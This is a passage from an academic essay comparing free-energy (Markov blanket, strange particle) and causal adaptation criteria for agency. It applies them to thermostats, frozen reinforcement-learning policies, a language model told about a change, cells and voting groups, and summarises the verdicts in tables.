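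Every link in the table fits Friston and colleagues' rules for sparse coupling. The room affects the controller only through the sensor, and the controller affects the room only through the heater. But this depends on describing the heater by its power. If we used the radiator's surface temperature instead, an external state would act directly on an active one, because a cold room cools a radiator faster. The rules don't allow that.

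Only the room acts on the sensor, and only the controller acts on the heater. Under the usual conditions on noise and starting states, the thermostat therefore has a Markov blanket over whole histories.

Whether the controller and the room are independent at a single moment, given the sensor and the heater, depends on the strengths of the links. Suppose that, in a smooth version of the loop, each of the four parts decays at rate 1, responds with strength 1 to the part before it and receives equal, independent noise. One link is negative because a warm reading reduces the heater's power. With these values, the conditional independence is exact in the steady state. Halving the heater's effect on the room leaves a conditional correlation of roughly 0.01 between the controller and the room.

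The thermostat also meets the coupling condition for a strange particle, because the heater affects the controller only by warming the room, which changes the sensor reading. This follows from Friston and colleagues' definition, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves.

The label also requires the thermostat to be conservative and to encode exact beliefs about both the outside and its own actions. A well-made device with very little noise might come close to being conservative.

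An on–off controller fails this last requirement. It records only when the reading crossed 20, so a room that stays at 19 degrees all night and one that stays at 5 leave it in the same state. A controller that adjusts the power in proportion to the reading keeps the whole history of the reading and could pass. Even this controller may be too simple if the weather counts as a separate external state, because Friston and colleagues require at least one internal statistic for every external state that matters. The proportional controller might therefore be a strange particle and the on–off controller is not, although neither changes its rule when the heater starts to cool.

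Friston and colleagues credit a thermostat with only a "weak sort of sentient behaviour", where sentience means behaviour that rests on inference. They describe the step from conservative to strange particles as one from control to planning. A thermostat is a textbook example of control, but its wiring makes it a strange particle, which puts it on the planning side. Adding a wire that carried the heater's on/off state directly to the controller would make the thermostat an ordinary particle. Counting the end of that wire as a second sensor would make it strange again.

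### Frozen policies and the training that produced them

Kenton and colleagues also conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process counts as an agent but the learned policy generally does not, because most trained programs would pursue a different policy only if somebody retrained them in a different environment.

Suppose a program learns to play the mouse on the icy floor, where going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. The developers then freeze the policy and make the ice so slippery that the mouse keeps its footing only 25% of the time. The program still goes right and gets the cheese only 30% of the time. If training had continued, it would have learned to go left and get the cheese 70% of the time again. On the original floor, the frozen program and one that was still able to learn could behave identically and get the same score for goal-directedness, because the score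 takes the policy as given, regardless of what produced it.

*Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024) starts from the slot-machine example in the appendix to *Discovering Agents* and formalises the step from a graph of the learning process to a graph of the settled policy. It compares the first graph to Dennett's physical stance and the second to his intentional stance.

A training procedure and the policy it produces are an agent only together, and neither passes the test alone. A rule such as "do more of whatever was rewarded" is as fixed as the thermostat's. When the rewards change, the rule stays the same and only the policy it produces changes. Ånestrand's description of training procedures as non-agentic is therefore compatible with Kenton and colleagues, though the two seem to conflict.

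It is unclear how far back we should go in counting a system's makers. In the discussion of the summary post by Kenton and colleagues, one of the paper's co-authors argued that a spinal reflex reflects an "agentic decision by evolution", since humans who had evolved in a different world would have different reflexes, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. Beni and Friston, by contrast, deny that evolution has purposes, because selection does not compare possible futures. The adaptation test requires only that behaviour would fit its consequences if those consequences were different, so it doesn't require foresight.

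The same author suggested a narrower category of "proper agents", which adapt by themselves instead of relying on the process that made them. Humans would qualify because they can adjust to a new environment without evolving again. An ant that decides to fight for its queen probably would not quite qualify. The author called these ideas half-developed, and they do not yet amount to a definition.

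Roman Leventov, another participant, objected that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and that a device together with its creation process is a very odd physical system. He suggested calling the systems in the paper "consequentialists" instead. That word would avoid some misunderstandings, but it wouldn't tell us whether to include the designer. Kenton and colleagues defend including the creation process because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it. For example, we can't explain why the frozen program goes right on the new ice without looking at the old ice.

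The free energy account, by contrast, easily fits a frozen policy, with its inputs as sensory states, the activity of its network as internal states and its outputs as active states. Friston and colleagues assume fixed laws of motion, so they set aside slow changes in the parameters of those laws, which they associate with learning rather than inference. Training changes the network's parameters, and they leave open how inference supports learning.

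### A language model that hears about a change

Suppose a language model is tidying a folder with a command that archives old files. The user mentions that the command now deletes files permanently, and the model switches to a different command. The message does not change the model's weights, so it is not obvious that its policy has changed.

If the policy is the fixed function from the whole conversation to the next action, the message is just another input, and the model fails the adaptation test for the same reason as the thermostat. But this reading is too strict, because it would also exclude people. On a broad enough description, a person's brain is also a fixed system that responds to everything that has happened to it.

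Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people would usually adapt if told, as they easily can be in natural language, that their actions had different consequences. By the same standard, the language model's policy is the rule it follows for the rest of the conversation. That rule has changed, so the model passes, at least for this change. Kenton and colleagues do not discuss this case, but their claim that learned policies "in general" are not agents leaves room for policies that adapt without retraining.

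MacDermott and colleagues come closer to addressing it. They use Dennett's four kinds of agent, which adapt by evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They suggest that language models probably belong in the last and highest group, because people can teach them some things in the prompt and they learn a great deal from human writing during training.

Leventov makes a related criticism of how Kenton and colleagues model learning. Their mouse example assumes that policies change only between rounds. An agent that can reflect may switch policy after a single event, and other players who know this can plan around it. In a conversation, the modeller has to decide whether a message belongs to the current round or starts a new one.

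A thermostat with a selector for heating and cooling is a more awkward comparison. If somebody moves the selector when the cooling unit arrives, the thermostat reverses its rule, much as the model changed its behaviour after the message. This thermostat therefore also adapts by the standard that the language model meets. But its designers foresaw the one change it can handle, whereas the language model can respond to many changes that nobody listed in advance. MacDermott and colleagues would count this as a difference in robustness, meaning the range of changes to which a system adapts appropriately, but a yes-or-no test puts the two systems in the same category.

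An experimenter would also need to check that the model is protecting the files and not just reacting to the word "delete". Three versions of the conversation would help:

1. The user says that the command now deletes files. The model should stop using it.
2. The user says the same thing, but adds that a backup will restore every file tonight. The model should have much less reason to avoid the command.
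3. The user says nothing, and the model sees files disappear after it runs the command. If it stops, it can learn about consequences without being told.

The second version cuts the link between the choice of command and the survival of the files, as in the test for a terminal arrow. If the model still avoids the command, the user's wording may be the reason. But an extra sentence can also change the model's priorities, as in Ward and colleagues' GPT-4 conversations.

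None of this shows whether the model is a strange particle. Its incoming text could be the sensory states, its computation the internal states and its outgoing text the active states. The model also processes its own output. It meets the coupling condition if that output reaches it as part of the incoming transcript, but not if we draw a direct link from each word to the next step of the computation.

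Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so they are not conservative. A modeller could avoid this result by treating the random numbers as another input. Friston and colleagues similarly allow noise in the sensory states to be reclassified as fast external states. Treating the random numbers as input would change the verdict, even though the model would handle information about the command in the same way.

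### A cell

MacDermott and colleagues list bacteria as agents without working through the test. Suppose a bacterium swims towards sugar, and an experimenter replaces the sugar with a useless chemical that fits the same receptors. If the bacterium keeps swimming towards it, its behaviour hasn't responded to a change in what swimming achieves. Its descendants might lose the habit over many generations, but then the lineage would have adapted rather than the individual bacterium. The same bacterium might adjust to other changes within its lifetime, so one experiment can't show whether it passes the test for every change and timescale.

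A cell is probably not a strange particle, even though cells are the standard illustration of a Markov blanket. Its active states (protein filaments) push and pull on its internal states (the cell's contents). Random fluctuations are also harder to neglect in something so small.

A smooth, nearly noiseless thermostat therefore comes closer to being a strange particle than a cell does. This is awkward for Friston and colleagues, who associate strange particles with agency and autonomy. They could reply that only some deeper part of the cell should count as internal, since they introduce strange particles as having some internal states that active states do not directly influence. For this reply to work, someone would have to identify that part and show that it encodes beliefs about the cell's own actions.

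### Groups and their members

The causal algorithms separate agents by their utilities, so the number of agents in a football match depends on the model's last variable. If that variable is the goal difference, players on both sides would change their play if the referee started counting goals differently, so terminal arrows link all 22 players to it. Algorithm 2 then gives them the same colour and treats the two teams as a single agent, even though one team wants the goal difference to rise and the other wants it to fall.

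If the modeller adds the league points that each side receives, the goal difference becomes a means and each team has a utility of its own. The algorithm then finds two agents, but it still merges the eleven players on each side because it cannot separate players who share a utility. A personal bonus for scoring would not separate a striker from the rest of the team, since the shared points still link them.

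A single diagram also cannot show a player both as an agent and as part of a larger agent, because each decision gets only one colour. Modellers need a detailed diagram for the players and a coarser one for the team, like the two diagrams for the actor-critic system. Markov blankets can be nested, so a cell, the player it belongs to and the player's team can each have one.

In *As One and Many* (2025), Waade, Olesen and colleagues studied how a group relates to its members in this nested picture. They hold that a collective with its own Markov blanket is itself an active inference agent. Researchers write the members' models but not the group's, so they have to infer the group's model from how the group behaves.

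The researchers built a small artificial group to test this. It plays a game with three slot machines. One gives the preferred outcome 80% of the time, and the others give it 20% of the time. A sensory member passes each outcome on to 4, 8, 16 or 100 internal members. Each internal member picks a machine by active inference, and an active member turns their votes into the group's choice. The researchers then fitted the same kind of model to the group's inputs and outputs, as if the group were a single person in a psychology experiment. They estimated one number, action precision, which is high when an agent reliably picks the option it rates best.

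| Experiment | Estimated precision of the group |
|---|---|
| Identical members, choice drawn in proportion to votes | the same as the members' |
| Members differ in precision | rises with their average, but more slowly |
| The option with most votes always wins | rises much more steeply, especially in large groups |
| Members want different outcomes | much lower |

The voting rule matters so much because a majority cancels out individual mistakes. Suppose each member picks the better of two options 60% of the time. A group that follows one randomly drawn vote is also right 60% of the time, but a group of 101 that follows the majority is right about 98% of the time, so it looks far more decisive than any of its members.

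The last experiment shows how a fitted model can mislead. Waade and colleagues explain that conflicting votes make the group's choices more random. Because the fitted model assumes that the group has the usual preference, it represents disagreement among the members as carelessness in the group. Waade and colleagues acknowledge a similar ambiguity between low precision and no preference, since both produce random choices. Their method also works well only for precisions up to about 1, because agents with higher precision behave almost identically.

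Waade and colleagues measure how a group agent would relate to its members, but they do not test whether the group is an agent. They placed the blanket by hand and chose a model they knew would suit the game. They also gave the members accurate beliefs about the machines but no way to learn. If somebody secretly swapped the machines, the members would keep favouring the old one, and so would the group. The group therefore counts as an agent by their standard but fails the adaptation test. A group whose members could learn would probably pass both.

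### The verdicts side by side

An asterisk marks a verdict that researchers have stated in print. The others come from applying the published definitions.

| System | Adaptation | Graded goal-directedness | A blanket alone | Strange particle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in a pipe | No*: it stays the same size if the pipe widens | Zero if the pipes vary enough | Yes: its outer layers screen off its core | No: the inner layer acts directly on the core |
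| Coupled pendulums | No: their laws of motion ignore what swinging achieves | Zero: each has only one option at any moment | Disputed: Kirchhoff and colleagues say yes*, but both pendulums push the beam | No: the beam doesn't divide into sensory and active states |
| Thermostat | No*: it keeps its rule when the heater cools | Maximal with a normal heater | Yes over whole histories, if its only contacts are the sensor and heater | Possible with a smooth controller and very little noise |
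| Thermostat with designer, or policy with training process | Yes*: the rule would have been different | High before and after the change | Unsettled: the theory holds the laws of motion fixed | Unsettled, for the same reason |
| Frozen policy | No, in general*: it needs retraining | High where it learned to do well | Yes over whole histories, if inputs and outputs are its only contacts | Possible if it is noiseless and encodes the right beliefs |
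| Language model told of a change | Yes, if its policy is the rule it follows afterwards | Depends on the goal and the task | Yes, on the same terms as a frozen policy | Not while it picks words at random |
| Cell | Yes for bacteria*, though some changes may take generations | Above zero if it finds food more often than chance | Yes*: its surface separates its contents from the outside | Doubtful: its filaments act on its contents |
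| Group | Yes for football teams*, if the members respond to changes | Low if the members want opposite things | Yes in the slot-machine group*, by design | No in the slot-machine group: members choose partly at random |

### Where the disagreements come from

The free energy and causal criteria disagree about the thermostat and the frozen policy mainly because the free energy account classifies a system by its actual dynamics. Reversing the heater gives the system new equations of motion. We can look for a Markov blanket in the new system, but we can't learn from the result whether the controller responded to the change. The causal test checks whether the controller's rule differs between the original and reversed systems. Maximum entropy goal-directedness resembles the free energy account in this respect, since it scores one policy in one environment.

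The creation process matters for the same reason. A thermostat's rule differs between the two versions only if the change happens early enough for the designers to respond to it. Once we fix the dynamics of the finished thermostat, the description no longer includes its designers.

The accounts also assign the thermostat different goals. Suppose it is always 10 degrees outside and the cooling unit runs constantly, keeping the room at −2. If a system's typical states are its preferred ones, the thermostat now prefers a freezing room and has achieved it. In a causal model that includes the designers, the goal is still a room near 20 degrees, and the thermostat is far from achieving it. The graded measure can support either description, depending on whether the investigator tests for the goal of reaching 20 degrees or looks for the utility function that best fits the thermostat's choices.

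The two criteria classify groups differently because the causal algorithms label variables as decisions without determining which physical parts belong to the agent. The thermostat's switch can be a decision even if the people responsible for its rule live in another city. The free energy account requires a boundary between inside and outside before beliefs can be attributed to anything. In practice, someone often supplies this boundary, as Waade and colleagues did for their group.

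### Neither criterion implies the other

Suppose we modify the thermostat so that every morning it runs its unit for a few minutes, checks whether the temperature reading rises or falls, and chooses its rule for the day accordingly. If we replace the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat reverses its rule the next morning, so it passes the adaptation test without help from its designers.

Suppose the controller's casing is so poor that the room temperature directly disturbs its circuits. An external state then acts on the internal states without going through the sensor. If the sensor is noisy, the circuits carry information about the room that the histories of the sensor and heater do not contain, so there is no blanket between the controller and the room. The morning test still works as long as the disturbance is mild.

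| | Circuits shielded from the room | Room disturbs the circuits directly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | blanket, no adaptation | neither |
| Rule chosen by a morning test | both | adaptation, no blanket |

A system can have a Markov blanket without adapting, like the shielded thermostat with a fixed rule, or adapt without having a blanket, like the unshielded thermostat with the morning test. With a smooth controller and negligible noise, the shielded thermostat could even be a strange particle.

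A defender of the Markov blanket criterion could count the disturbed circuits as a second sensor and look for internal states behind them. But if the disturbance reaches every part of the controller, no internal states remain, and Friston and colleagues require a particle to have some.

An assumption about a particular kind of system could connect the two criteria. For example, a cell that has to repair its membrane in changing conditions may keep its Markov blanket only if it adapts. Neither definition implies this, so biologists would have to establish it by studying cells.
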